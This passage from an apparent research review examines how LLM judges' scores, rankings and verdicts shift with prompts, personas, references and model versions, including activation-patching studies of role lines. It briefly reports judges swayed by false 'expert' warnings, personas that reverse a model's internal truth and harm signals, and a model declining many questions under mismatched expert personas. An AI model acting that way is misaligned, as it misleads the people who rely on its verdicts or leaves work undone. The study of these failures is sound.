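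Most of the models changed little. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which had been too lenient, became stricter with both the most polite and the rudest prompts, and its chance-corrected agreement with human raters rose from 0.43 to about 0.48. Across all the models, a standard measure of how well the top ten results are ordered, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.011 on average. The full rankings moved more. The lowest average Kendall's tau with the neutral prompt's ranking was 0.743, which means that about one pair in eight swapped places if there are no ties. The rude prompts also discouraged explanations, so they differed in more than tone.

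A judge can also stop distinguishing between items, and rescaling its scores can't fix that. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, documented this when they replaced Mistral-Small 3.1 with version 3.2 and kept the prompt the same. The new version gave 93% of 300 research proposals the same score, although it wrote a different justification for each. The average score rose, so anyone looking only at the average would have concluded that the new judge was more lenient. However, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% also changed.

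### What the scores are for

A judge that takes half a point off every chatbot doesn't change their ranking. *Omni-Persona* (2026), a benchmark for personalised AI assistants, replaced its judge with another model that gave most of the 11 competitors lower scores on answerable questions. The rank correlation between the two judges' results was 0.91 on the main measure, but only 0.66 on the share of answerable questions that each competitor got right. Repeated judging can make a ranking more stable. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), which averaged 64 verdicts on each solution to a research-level maths problem, changing the prompt shifted the scores but left rank correlations above 0.9.

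Whether a paper clears a pass mark depends on the level of the scores, not only on how they rank the papers. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026), in *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, gave three models the same prompt and 300 ICLR papers. All three rated accepted papers higher than rejected ones. But the median rating for a rejected paper was 4 from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models and 6 from Google's Gemini. A 6 means just above the acceptance threshold, so a typical rejected paper would have passed under Gemini's ratings.

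Small shifts in scores change the most decisions when many scores are near the cutoff. At ICLR 2024, 33.9% of human ratings were 5 and 24.1% were 6, according to *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026). *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) modelled ICLR 2026 as accepting the papers with the highest average ratings. In that model, about 30% of decisions would have flipped if one randomly chosen reviewer had changed their rating by one step on the scale.

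Correcting the level of a model's scores helps, but it doesn't remove all the errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models' offsets from the human scores ranged from +30 to −189 points, but their correlations with those scores were all between 0.47 and 0.56. With a pass mark of 600, one of the harshest models, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. Sunkavalli then corrected its scores by the average offset on 100 essays that people had graded. Wrong fails dropped to 10%, but wrong passes rose from 1% to 16%, so about a quarter of the essays still got the wrong result.

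Safety thresholds also depend on the level of the scores. When *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) replaced a strict policy wording with a lenient one, between 32% and 70.5% of labels changed, depending on the model, almost all of them from unsafe to safe. That is a reasonable response to a looser policy, but it means that two published rates of unsafe content aren't comparable unless the judges used the same threshold.

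Comparisons over time have the same problem. Switching from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the scores of the same Brazilian essays by an average of 133 points. A school that switched versions between two year groups could have mistaken the lower scores for a decline in students' writing.

Some published error figures make it impossible to tell level from order. Root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference, combines the offset with the spread of the differences:

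RMSE² = offset² + (standard deviation of differences)²

For Qin and colleagues' first prompt, this is 2.13 + 1.34, so the offset accounts for about 61% of the total. For the Area Chair prompt, it is 0.04 + 1.33, and the offset accounts for 3%. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, tested other prompts on 1,500 papers from the same conference. Giving one Qwen model the guidelines of another conference, NeurIPS, cut its RMSE from 3.06 to 2.07. Making it add or subtract a point for each item on a checklist raised the RMSE from 3.22 to 4.42. Both changes are large, but without the offsets or rank correlations, we can't tell whether the model ranked the papers better or worse.

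### Differences between research areas

A single rescaling can also hide errors that cancel out across the collection. Qin and colleagues used the standard prompt with DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They rescaled each model's ratings to match the human average and spread, then looked at seven research areas separately.

In generative models and reinforcement learning, the remaining offsets were at most 0.11 points in either direction. In learning theory, all four models rated papers too low, by 0.36 to 0.62 points, but ranked them relatively well. In societal AI ethics, they rated papers too high and ranked them less well. The human ratings were also less consistent there. The reliability of the reviewers' average, where 1 is perfect, was 0.601, compared with 0.725 in generative models, so inconsistent human ratings may explain some of the weaker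 ranking.

The models' offsets also varied with features of the papers. Qin and colleagues compared the third of papers with the longest titles to the third with the shortest, adjusting for research area, other features and the rating that SciBERT predicted from the text. The offsets were 0.74 to 0.91 points higher for the long titles. Papers dense with formulas had offsets 0.10 to 0.29 points lower. Titles and formulas also reflect what a paper is about, so these associations don't show that shortening a title would lower the paper's score.

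Correcting the models' scores separately for each area can change the overall ranking. If a learning-theory paper has 5.8 and a reinforcement-learning paper has 6.0, adding half a point to the first puts it ahead. Whether it should rank higher depends on whether human scores mean the same thing in both fields. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, found signs that they don't. Among ICLR 2026 papers with an average score near 5, the acceptance rates of two topics typically differed by about 6 percentage points. The models may be too hard on learning theory, or its human reviewers may be more generous than those in other fields. If the reviewers are more generous, a separate correction for each area would build that generosity into the models' scores.

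## What happens inside a model when it is told its role?

Most experiments so far compare a judge's prompt with its verdicts, so they show that a role line can change a score but not how. Wang, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers*, examined the model's internals to find the mechanism. Their judges decided whether a passage was relevant to a search query. The results suggest that the role mostly affects how the model answers and leaves its internal representation of the passage almost unchanged. But many of the role lines they tested were instructions to judge badly, so the results are limited evidence about ordinary roles.

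### Six hundred role lines

Wang and colleagues wrote a role line with three blanks, for an adjective, a modal verb and an adverb. A positive version begins "You are a capable search assistant that can rank passages accurately", and a negative version might describe an "unreliable" assistant that ranks them "wrongly". They combined ten positive adjectives, three modal verbs (can, will and shall) and ten positive adverbs to make 300 positive role lines, then used the same modal verbs with ten negative adjectives and ten negative adverbs to make 300 negative ones. They kept the rest of the prompt the same.

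The main model was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which the exam study also tested. It answered yes-or-no questions about relevance, both pointwise and pairwise, and its answers determined the order of the search results.

The study scored each ranking with nDCG@10, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain over the top ten results. Each relevant passage's credit is divided by log₂(rank + 1), so lower places count for less, and the total is divided by the best possible total. Suppose a query has two equally relevant passages. If they come first and third, the total is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The best possible total, with the passages first and second, is 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the score is 0.92. If they come ninth and tenth, the score is 0.36.

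On TREC-DL 2019, a standard set of queries, the negative role lines scored between 0.094 and 0.555 depending on the wording, while the positive ones varied much less. A score near 0.1 suggests that the model pushed relevant passages towards the bottom, which roughly follows the instruction to "rank passages wrongly". This may be why these role lines damaged the order of the results more than the stricter prompts for papers and essays did, since those were instructions to give lower scores, not a worse order.

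Positive role lines helped only a little. In one pointwise test, they scored 0.668, compared with 0.647 for a prompt with no role line. That test reordered only ten passages per query, which limits how low a bad ranking can score, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the wider range above. In pairwise judging, some positive role lines did worse than no role line, and some negative ones did better. "Expert" was one of the ten positive adjectives, so the word did not improve accuracy much here.

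### Copying activity from one run to another

A language model splits its prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). At each token, every layer updates a long list of numbers called activations. Components called attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. At the last token of the prompt, the model turns its activations into a score, or logit, for each possible next token. The higher the logit for "Yes" compared with "No", the more likely the model is to answer yes.

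Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another to find out which ones affect the output. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, gives the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". If copying an activation from the first run into the second changes the answer to "Paris", that activation carried information about the landmark.

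Wang and colleagues did the same with role lines, in three runs:

1. **Clean run:** the model gets a positive role line, a query and a passage, and the researchers save its activations.
2. **Corrupted run:** the model gets the same prompt with a negative role line.
3. **Patched run:** the model gets the corrupted prompt again, but the researchers overwrite its activations in one place with the saved ones.

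Every word that fills a blank is a single token, so the two prompts line up token by token. The measure of success is the normalised logit difference:

(LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

Here LD is the logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No". Suppose the passage is relevant and the three runs give these logits:

| Run | "Yes" | "No" | LD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5 | 2 | 3 |
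| Corrupted | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| Patched | 3 | 2 | 1 |

The result is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, so the patch undid half of the negative role's effect. A result of 0 means the patch changed nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the clean answer.

In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) recommend the logit difference because components of a model mostly add to logits. The same addition to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. They also warn that patching traces only what differs between the two prompts, which here is the difference between a good role and a bad one, not the effect of having a role.

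### From the role line to the last token

Wang and colleagues patched each part of the prompt separately, using ten pairs of role lines and 100 samples for each way of judging. In the early layers, the role information was at the role line's tokens. In the middle layers, it interacted moderately with the task instruction. In the later layers, it moved to the last token, where the model produces its answer. Patching the passage or the query had almost no effect.

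The result for the passage is informative because the role line came first and could have changed how the model processed the passage. In these models, a token can draw only on the tokens before it. When the researchers moved the role line after the passage, the line could no longer affect how the model processed the passage, yet the path stayed much the same.

No single attention head restored much of the clean answer. The strongest, in layer 14, had a normalised logit difference of 0.124 at the last token. But when the researchers replaced the output of the ten strongest last-token heads with its average, the pointwise nDCG@10 for negative role lines rose from 0.467 to 0.637, nearly the score with no role line. Doing the same to the ten strongest passage heads raised it only to 0.482. The last-token heads also contribute to correct answers, since removing their normal output cut the average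 probability of the correct answer from 0.790 to 0.674 when the model judged single passages with a positive role line.

Role information followed a similar path in two other models, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, but moved at different layers. In Qwen, it began moving to the last token only around layer 20.

Poonia and Jain (2025), in *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, found a comparable path in models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They gave the models multiple-choice questions and changed one word of the persona, such as "good student" to "bad student". Early layers processed the meaning of that word, and attention in the middle layers used it to shape the answer. Poonia and Jain found large effects in the early layers' MLPs, the parts of a layer that process each token separately, while Wang and colleagues found no notable effect there. The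 personas also had a much smaller effect on the answers in Poonia and Jain's study, where the average probability of the correct answer was only 0.0027 lower with negative personas than with positive ones.

### Why the adverb mattered most

When Wang and colleagues patched the three words separately, the adverb restored the most, followed by the adjective, and the modal verb restored very little. Their explanation is that an adjective such as "clumsy" describes the model's ability, while an adverb such as "wrongly" specifies how to do the task. That would make the adverb closer to a scoring rule than to a role. This fits the exam study, where the two marking rules lowered scores far more than the word "harsh" did.

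The comparison between the words isn't quite fair. The adverb comes after the adjective, so its activations can include information from the adjective. The positive and negative role lines also took their modal verbs from the same set of three, so patching the modal verb could restore little. Following instructions can't explain everything either, because role lines with words like "awful" and "sadly" also made the rankings worse, and neither word is an instruction to rank in the wrong order.

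### Reading the passage and giving the answer

If the role barely changes how the model represents the passage but strongly affects the last token, the role probably changes how the model answers more than how it reads the text. Research on other judges makes this plausible. In *Beyond Scores*, Vasava and Jiang (2026) inserted errors into news summaries and patched two models trained to rate them. Both models registered an error at the altered word in the first few layers. In one of them, Themis, the information reached the last token around layers 13 to 15, and the rating took shape around layer 26. A role could therefore change how the model uses information about the text once it reaches the last token.

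*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) also reports signs that judging and answering are partly separate. Five models each used some of the same components whether they had to give a rating or a label, and later components turned the result into the requested format. In Qwen2.5-7B, copying the shared components' activity from a five-star rating prompt into a prompt that the model would otherwise have answered "No" changed the answer to a positive label at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. The transfer usually failed in the other models, so the separation is less clear there. Neither study varied the line that tells the model its role.

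Patching the passage tokens also can't rule out every effect of the role on how the model reads. The role could leave the model's representation of the passage unchanged but make the last token draw on different parts of it. For example, a judge told to look for mistakes might give more weight to one doubtful sentence, and a patch on the passage might not reveal that change in reading.

Patching one place at a time can also miss combined effects. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a circuit that works only when two components are both clean, so restoring either one alone does nothing. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, propose testing such combinations directly. When they tested two connected attention heads in GPT-2 small, an old and much smaller model, changing the first head typically altered the second's effect by only 2.6%. The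 problem may therefore be minor in some cases, but Wang and colleagues don't report a comparable test of the role line and the passage.

The models tested had 7 to 8 billion parameters and answered only yes-or-no questions about relevance. A judge that explains its reasoning before giving a score has many more steps at which its role could affect the result. A judge described as "unreliable" is also unlikely to be used in practice. A moderator and a quality assessor are both supposed to do their jobs well, so different parts of the model may process the difference between those two roles.

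### When a persona reverses the signal

Stronger personas can change more than the last step. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, studied personas with a linear probe, a formula that turns a model's activations into a single number. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks, and trained a probe to predict how strongly each model preferred each task. The probe also separated true statements from false ones, although it had not been trained to, and on Gemma true statements scored 1.9 standard deviations higher on average.

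With a persona that called the model a compulsive liar, false statements on Gemma now scored 1.84 points higher than true ones. An evil persona reversed the harm signal too. Responses that fulfilled harmful requests scored 4.52 points lower than responses to harmless requests by default, but 1.15 points higher with the evil persona. A persona that claimed to have feelings, but had no inclination to lie or do harm, weakened both signals without reversing them. The effects were weaker on Qwen, where the evil persona narrowed the harm gap but did not reverse it.

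The wording of the persona prompt alone could produce such a change. To check this, Gilg and colleagues trained a second probe on a text encoder, a model that only converts text into numbers. This probe's harm gap shrank with the evil persona but did not reverse, so wording alone probably doesn't explain the reversal on Gemma. However, an instruction to lie also reversed the encoder's signal on truth, which makes the truth result harder to interpret.

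The probe measures what the model favours, which can differ from what it treats as true. A liar that prefers false statements still has to tell which ones are false. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) prompted Llama 3.3 70B to play historical figures and used probes trained on true and false statements. The model identified itself as the character every time, but the probes' readings changed little. Even after further training on 300 answers in character, the readings for falsehoods the character would have believed moved only 5% of the way from false to true.

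A truth signal isn't always this stable. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, first reversed a factuality signal in Gemma by telling the model it was "opposite day". They suspected the signal tracked the expected answer rather than the true one, so they retrained the probe with opposite-day examples. They then replayed a conversation in which the model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new signal held for basic science questions but reversed for questions about the conversation's topic.

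This effect could matter for a judge that checks long conversations. Replaying someone else's script also produced it, so the model did not need to have written the conversation itself. But the script appeared as the model's own earlier turns, while a judge usually sees a conversation as quoted text. Quoting may offer some protection, since a science-fiction story clearly presented as a story had a much weaker effect, but the study did not test judges.

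## Does calling the judge an expert or a fact-checker make it more accurate?

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all publish prompt advice or templates that give the model a role, often an expert one such as "You are an expert AI tax analyst". Expert titles have rarely raised accuracy on factual questions and have sometimes lowered it. But the main tests measured how well models answer questions, which is somewhat different from judging. "Fact-checker" names a task rather than a level of knowledge, and how well a fact-checker does that task depends heavily on what it checks each claim against.

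### Expert titles in question answering

*When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful* (Zheng, Pei and colleagues, 2023) tested 162 roles, 112 of them occupations and the rest relationships such as mother or friend. Nine open models answered 2,410 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of academic knowledge, with each role and with none. No role made the models significantly more accurate than having no role, and some made them less accurate. The models did slightly better with roles that matched the subject of the question than with other roles.

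Picking the best role for each question after the fact would have raised accuracy considerably, but much of that gain seems to have been luck. With 162 attempts at a four-option question, at least one can easily be right by chance, and methods that tried to pick the role in advance often did no better than random choice.

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a Wharton School report, tested newer models on harder questions. Six models answered 198 PhD-level science questions and 300 questions on engineering, law and chemistry, answering each question 25 times with every prompt. On the science questions, no expert persona reliably helped any model. On the second set, only Gemini 2.0 Flash improved significantly with expert personas. Calling it an engineering expert, for example, raised its accuracy by 8.9 percentage points.

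Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no such gain. Its one significant improvement, 9.8 points on the science questions, came with the persona of a young child who "sometimes mixes things up". That improvement can't be due to expertise, and we should expect a few odd results among so many combinations of model and persona.

Personas with little knowledge hurt accuracy more consistently. OpenAI's o4-mini did worse on the science questions as a layperson, a young child or a toddler. A model can act as if it knew less than it does, but calling it an expert doesn't give it facts it never learned. When the expert persona's field was unrelated to the question, Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of 25 attempts, usually because it lacked the relevant expertise. A judge that did this would leave many items ungraded.

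The Wharton tests also used a system prompt that called the model "a very intelligent assistant", so even the baseline gave the model a flattering role. Zheng, Pei and colleagues used a baseline with no role and still found no benefit from adding one.

### Better style, worse recall

*Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) helps explain why people keep using expert personas even though they can reduce accuracy. On MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, accuracy fell from 71.6% without a persona to 68.0% with a very short expert persona and 66.3% with a long one. On open-ended questions, which an LLM judge scored out of 10, long expert personas raised the scores for extracting information by 0.65 and for science and engineering by 0.60, but lowered the scores for coding by 0.65 and for humanities by 0.20. There were only ten open-ended questions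 per category, so the smaller changes could be noise.

In one example, Mistral-7B had to work out how likely two dice are to total at least 3. Without a persona, it correctly answered 35/36. As a maths expert, it counted nine outcomes below 3, when there is only one. Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona makes the model concentrate on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts, but they did not test this directly. On models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, almost any persona improved the scores for reasoning, coding and science, whether or not it matched the question. This suggests that the improvement came from the extra text in the prompt rather than the claimed expertise.

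In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions with and without expert roles. Claude Haiku 4.5 then graded the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. With the most carefully matched roles, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.638 to 3.923, while clarity fell from 4.896 to 4.550. Accuracy fell slightly, from 4.054 to 4.005, and the overall average barely changed. The roles helped a little on requests for advice, but they lowered the average on requests for an explanation from 4.435 to 4.319.

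The role prompts encouraged professional terminology, so part of the gain in "depth" may come from the model judge rewarding technical vocabulary. Xiao and colleagues did not check the scores against human ratings. Their results, like those of Hu and colleagues, are therefore better evidence that expert personas change how answers read than that they make answers more useful.

### From answering to judging

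It is unclear whether a title that fails to improve a model's answers also fails to improve its verdicts. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (2026), which compares judging and answering on questions with false premises, among others, describes the link between doing the two well as "largely untested". The answer therefore has to come partly from what the two tasks have in common.

A judge that works from memory has to recall the same facts as a model answering the question. If an expert persona lowers a model's accuracy on MMLU by three to five points, it could plausibly lower the judge's accuracy by a similar amount. But a judge with the correct answer in its prompt has much less to recall. That may be why personas barely affected Qwen3-14B's quick verdicts in the SLMJury tests, which supplied the answer.

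The gains in style probably matter less for judging, since the verdict is often a single word or number. An expert persona might make the explanation sound more authoritative without improving the verdict, which could lead people to trust a wrong verdict more.

A judge that labels claims correct or incorrect also has to decide how sure it must be before accepting one. A role could change that threshold without changing what the model knows. The studies of multiple-choice question answering would not detect this change, because a model that has to pick one option can't do better or worse by being lenient.

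### Three ways to check a fact

A prompt that contains only "You are a fact-checker" gives the judge nothing to check facts against. In the paracetamol example, it doesn't supply the correct daily maximum to compare with the reply's 8 grams.

| The judge checks against | Question it answers | Verdict on the 8-gram claim | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplied source | Does the source support the claim? | Fail, unless the source has the same error | Errors in the source |
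| A reference answer | Does the reply agree with the known answer? | Fail | Errors in the reference, and claims it doesn't cover |
| Its own memory | Is the claim true, as far as the model knows? | Fail, if the model recalls the right dose | Facts it never learned, learned wrongly or that have changed since training |

Checking against a source can also reject true claims. If the reply correctly warns against combining paracetamol with heavy drinking but the leaflet doesn't mention alcohol, the warning counts as unsupported. A reference answer of "4 grams" gives the judge no way to assess the warning. The judge could check the dose against the reference and the warning from memory, but then a single "pass" would combine two verdicts of very different reliability.

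Models can judge poorly when they rely on memory alone. In *From Fact to Judgment*, Rabbani, Bozdag and Hakkani-Tür (2025) asked five small models whether statements based on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, were correct. Half the statements were true, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The models were right between 57.4% and 74.8% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two weakest, did much better in the SLMJury tests, where the prompt included the correct answer. Having the correct answer may account for only part of that gap, because the SLMJury tests used different questions and TruthfulQA is designed to mislead.

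Judges with reference answers can come close to human verdicts on simple questions. Badshah and Sajjad (2024), in *Reference-Guided Verdict*, compared three models' verdicts with the majority vote of three graduate students, using 100 questions from each of three sets. Cohen's kappa reached 0.93 on TriviaQA. Agreement was weaker on TruthfulQA, where Mistral 7B had a kappa of 0.78 in one of the better cases. TruthfulQA was also harder for the students to mark. All three gave the same verdict on 82% to 86% of its answers, compared with 93% to 99% on TriviaQA. Every judge had the reference, so the study doesn't show how much the reference improved the verdicts.

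A judge that has evidence can still be swayed by the rest of its prompt. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed for itself that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, but still rejected the work because of a false "expert" warning. The wording of a source may matter too. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) found that models followed supplied text more when it was formal or appealed to authority, and less when it was tentative.

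### When the judge disagrees with the reference

A reference answer helps only if the judge uses it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models by replacing correct references with false ones. For each question, they prepared one answer that matched the correct reference and one that matched the false reference. The judge saw each answer with each reference and had to decide whether the two agreed, even if the reference was wrong. A judge that relied entirely on accurate memory would get both verdicts right with the correct reference and both wrong with the false one.

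On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% with correct references to 49.8% with false ones chosen at random from answers of the same type. A judge that rejected every answer would have scored 50%. Llama-3.3-70B fell to 36.2%, so it must have accepted at least 28% of the answers that contradicted its reference. Across all the models, accuracy dropped most when the answer and the false reference agreed, because the judges often rejected the answer anyway.

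These errors depended on the answers the models would have given on their own. Accuracy barely dropped when the false reference matched the judge's own wrong answer. References naming famous people lowered accuracy more than references naming obscure ones. Accuracy dropped less on questions about fast-changing facts, which is reassuring because up-to-date references are most useful there.

Newer models may largely avoid the problem. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four question sets. Qwen-3-30B lost 49.3 points on SciQ with random references, but the version trained to reason before answering lost only 13.8. Asking GPT-4o, an older model, to reason increased its loss on the same test from 48.7 to 66.2 points, but reduced its loss when the false references were plausible.

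Some of the random references were absurd. For a question about the best goalkeeper, the reference named someone who was not a footballer, and a human marker might also suspect a mistake. Plausible false references caused smaller drops for GPT-4o, between 8.4 and 22.0 points. Correcting a bad reference could even be useful if the judge reported the correction. Otherwise, someone reading the verdict may believe that it measures agreement with a reference the judge ignored. A prompt could ask for a separate warning when the reference looks wrong, though Lee and colleagues did not test this.

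### "Is this statement correct?" or "Is this speaker correct?"

Small changes in the question put to the judge can also move its threshold. Rabbani and colleagues took a true and a false answer to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and presented every answer in two ways. In one version, the model read a statement that this was the correct answer to the question and had to decide "Is this statement correct?" In the other, Speaker 1 asked the question, Speaker 2 gave the same answer, and the model had to decide whether Speaker 2 was correct.

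The change moved performance by 9.24% on average. That figure is the average size of the change in percentage points, taken separately for true and false answers on each model. Overall accuracy changed much less, by 3.5 points at most, because the changes for true and false answers mostly cancelled out. The rates at which the models accepted each kind of answer show what happened:

| Model | True answers accepted: statement → speaker | False answers accepted: statement → speaker | d′: statement → speaker |
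|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 60.2% → 75.1% | 19.7% → 32.7% | 1.11 → 1.13 |
| Mistral Small 3 | 56.6% → 75.4% | 9.6% → 21.5% | 1.47 → 1.48 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.6% → 84.4% | 24.1% → 35.6% | 1.33 → 1.38 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.0% → 37.0% | 20.3% → 22.2% | 0.45 → 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.3% → 25.7% | 16.5% → 14.5% | 0.49 → 0.41 |

The first three models accepted more answers, both true and false. Llama 3.1 8B accepted fewer of both, and Llama 3.2 3B hardly changed.

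The last column, calculated from the acceptance rates, separates knowledge from leniency. It uses a standard measure from psychology called d-prime:

d′ = z(true answers accepted) − z(false answers accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A d′ of 0 means the judge can't tell true answers from false ones. The measure assumes that the judge's evidence for both kinds of answer follows bell curves of equal width. On that assumption, the new question barely changed any model's ability to tell true from false. It mainly changed how readily the models said yes. The stricter reviewer prompts had a similar effect, shifting the scores more than they changed the ranking.

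This also explains why Mistral's accuracy rose from 73.5% to 77.0% although its d′ stayed the same. It rejected too many true answers with the first question, so becoming more lenient helped. On a collection of mostly false claims, the same leniency would have lowered its accuracy.

The two versions differ in more than the speaker. "The correct answer is" sets a higher bar than simply giving an answer, because a true but incomplete answer might not seem to be *the* correct one. *DialDefer* (Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues, 2026), a larger follow-up, gives an example in which GPT-4o mini rejected as too simple the statement that archaeologists spend most of their time digging, then accepted the same answer from a speaker.

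The follow-up also shows that the speaker's label can affect the verdict. Given the same dialogue, GPT-4o mini was less agreeable towards a second speaker labelled "LLM" than towards one labelled "User", meaning a human. The difference was 17.7 points on a measure of agreeableness that adds the rise in accepted true answers to the rise in accepted false ones, compared with the statement version.

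The direction of the shift can depend on the subject. GPT-4o scored −53 on graduate-level science, meaning it was much more sceptical of a speaker than of a statement, and +58 on personal disputes from Reddit. The correct answers for the Reddit disputes are less certain, because the researchers inferred who was overreacting from the most popular reply. Across ten kinds of content and five models, the average size of the shift was 15.9 points, while Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues found that overall accuracy changed by less than 2 points.

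Telling the judge, Qwen-2.5-7B, to be honest cut its agreeableness score from 33.8 to 10.4 on nine of the ten kinds of content, but its accuracy stayed at about 59%, and it became too sceptical on three of the nine. Further training raised accuracy to 81.2%, but the trained model agreed with everything in the Reddit disputes.

### Marking the conclusion instead of the argument

Unlike a fact-checker, a judge of rhetoric is supposed to ignore whether a claim is true, but many models fail to do so. In *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge*, Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a collection of 27,756 arguments for and against 1,263 claims that were subjective, harmful or known misinformation. They had 15 models rate, from 1 to 7, how persuasive the arguments were.

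The simplest test used single sentences with no argument. In one example, a model gave "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" a 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" a 6. Human raters gave both a 1, because neither sentence offers any evidence. All 15 models scored sentences higher when they matched what the models had learned in training, with average gaps of up to 3.4 points. The gap varied widely between models. For harmful claims with the first of four prompts, it was 0.78 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.56 for Aya-Expanse-8B.

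None of the four prompts that Zahraei and colleagues tried removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation. One defence of the models is that true claims really are more persuasive, at least to people who know the facts, but one of the prompts told the judge to assess the rhetoric whether or not it agreed. In 88% of the failures they analysed, the model's explanation mentioned that the sentence lacked evidence, but the score was still high.

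To separate belief from truth, researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained OLMo-3 7B on 1,002 documents praising him. The model's rating of "Soriel Anvik is smart" then rose from 1 to 6, and its rating of one strong argument against him fell from 7 to 1. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. These examples are extreme, as the average shifts were mostly between 1 and 2 points. The model also saw the same documents many times. Still, it had no facts about an invented person to track, so the training must have changed the ratings.

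The same bias appeared in tasks closer to everyday judging. Gemma-2-9B scored well-written essays 3.40 points lower when they reached a harmful conclusion, while Llama-3.1-8B scored them only 0.24 lower. When both sides of a debate gave speeches with the same structure, the side defending the truth tended to score higher.

Models' own beliefs also affected fact-checking against a source. Zahraei and colleagues gave seven models a document that supported a claim and tested whether they would say it did, even when the claim contradicted their training. On misinformation, the measured bias towards their own beliefs was 90% for Gemma-2-9B, 39% for GPT-4o mini and 19% for OLMo-3-7B. A judge with this bias might correctly call a false claim false but be wrong about whether the document supports it. Such a judge is unsuitable for checking whether a summary is faithful to an unreliable article.

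### What a role line can still do

A role line that names the job may still help a judge that has misunderstood the task. *Can LLMs Navigate Beliefs and Facts?* tested nine models on statements of belief and found that they tended to check whether the belief was true when the task was to recognise that the person held it. "You record what the speaker believes, whether or not it is true" is a better role line for that task than "You are an expert psychologist", because it tells the model which question to answer.

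Some evidence suggests that clearer task instructions help judges. When GPT-4o was given random false references, a more direct prompt reduced its loss of accuracy from 48.7 to 34.1 points on SciQ, and from 37.3 to 22.5 points on a set of general questions. These gains are larger than almost all of those from expert titles in question answering, though much of the loss remained. Basil and colleagues also recommend working on task instructions instead of adding an expert persona.

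A model's strong belief can override even a clear task, as happened when models rated arguments about bleach. But a prompt can also change what a model believes. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), models that received a false general belief in their system prompt held the matching false belief about a specific topic 83% of the time before any debate. A role line that describes the judge's opinions can therefore make it less accurate, even if those opinions were only meant to give it a character.

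For the paracetamol reply, the prompt "You are a world-leading toxicologist" doesn't specify what the judge should check or how strictly. "Mark the reply incorrect if its daily maximum differs from the reference, and say so if you think the reference is wrong" specifies both. Adding "You are a fact-checker" before that instruction probably does little harm, but the instruction already contains nearly everything the judge needs for the task.

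## How do judges treat harmful content and refusals?

A judge checking facts can compare the dose in a chatbot's reply with a reference answer, but a judge moderating content has no such reference until someone writes a policy. If it is asked only whether a post is harmful, it has to use its own standard. These standards differ widely between systems, and personas can shift them further. The standards can also affect a judge assessing quality, because one of the replies it compares may be a refusal to help.

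### Judging harm with and without a policy

The moderation system in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* flags a post when it estimates that the probability of a policy violation is above a threshold. The threshold sets how sure the model must be that the post meets the policy's definition of a violation. Lowering it catches more violations but also flags more acceptable posts.

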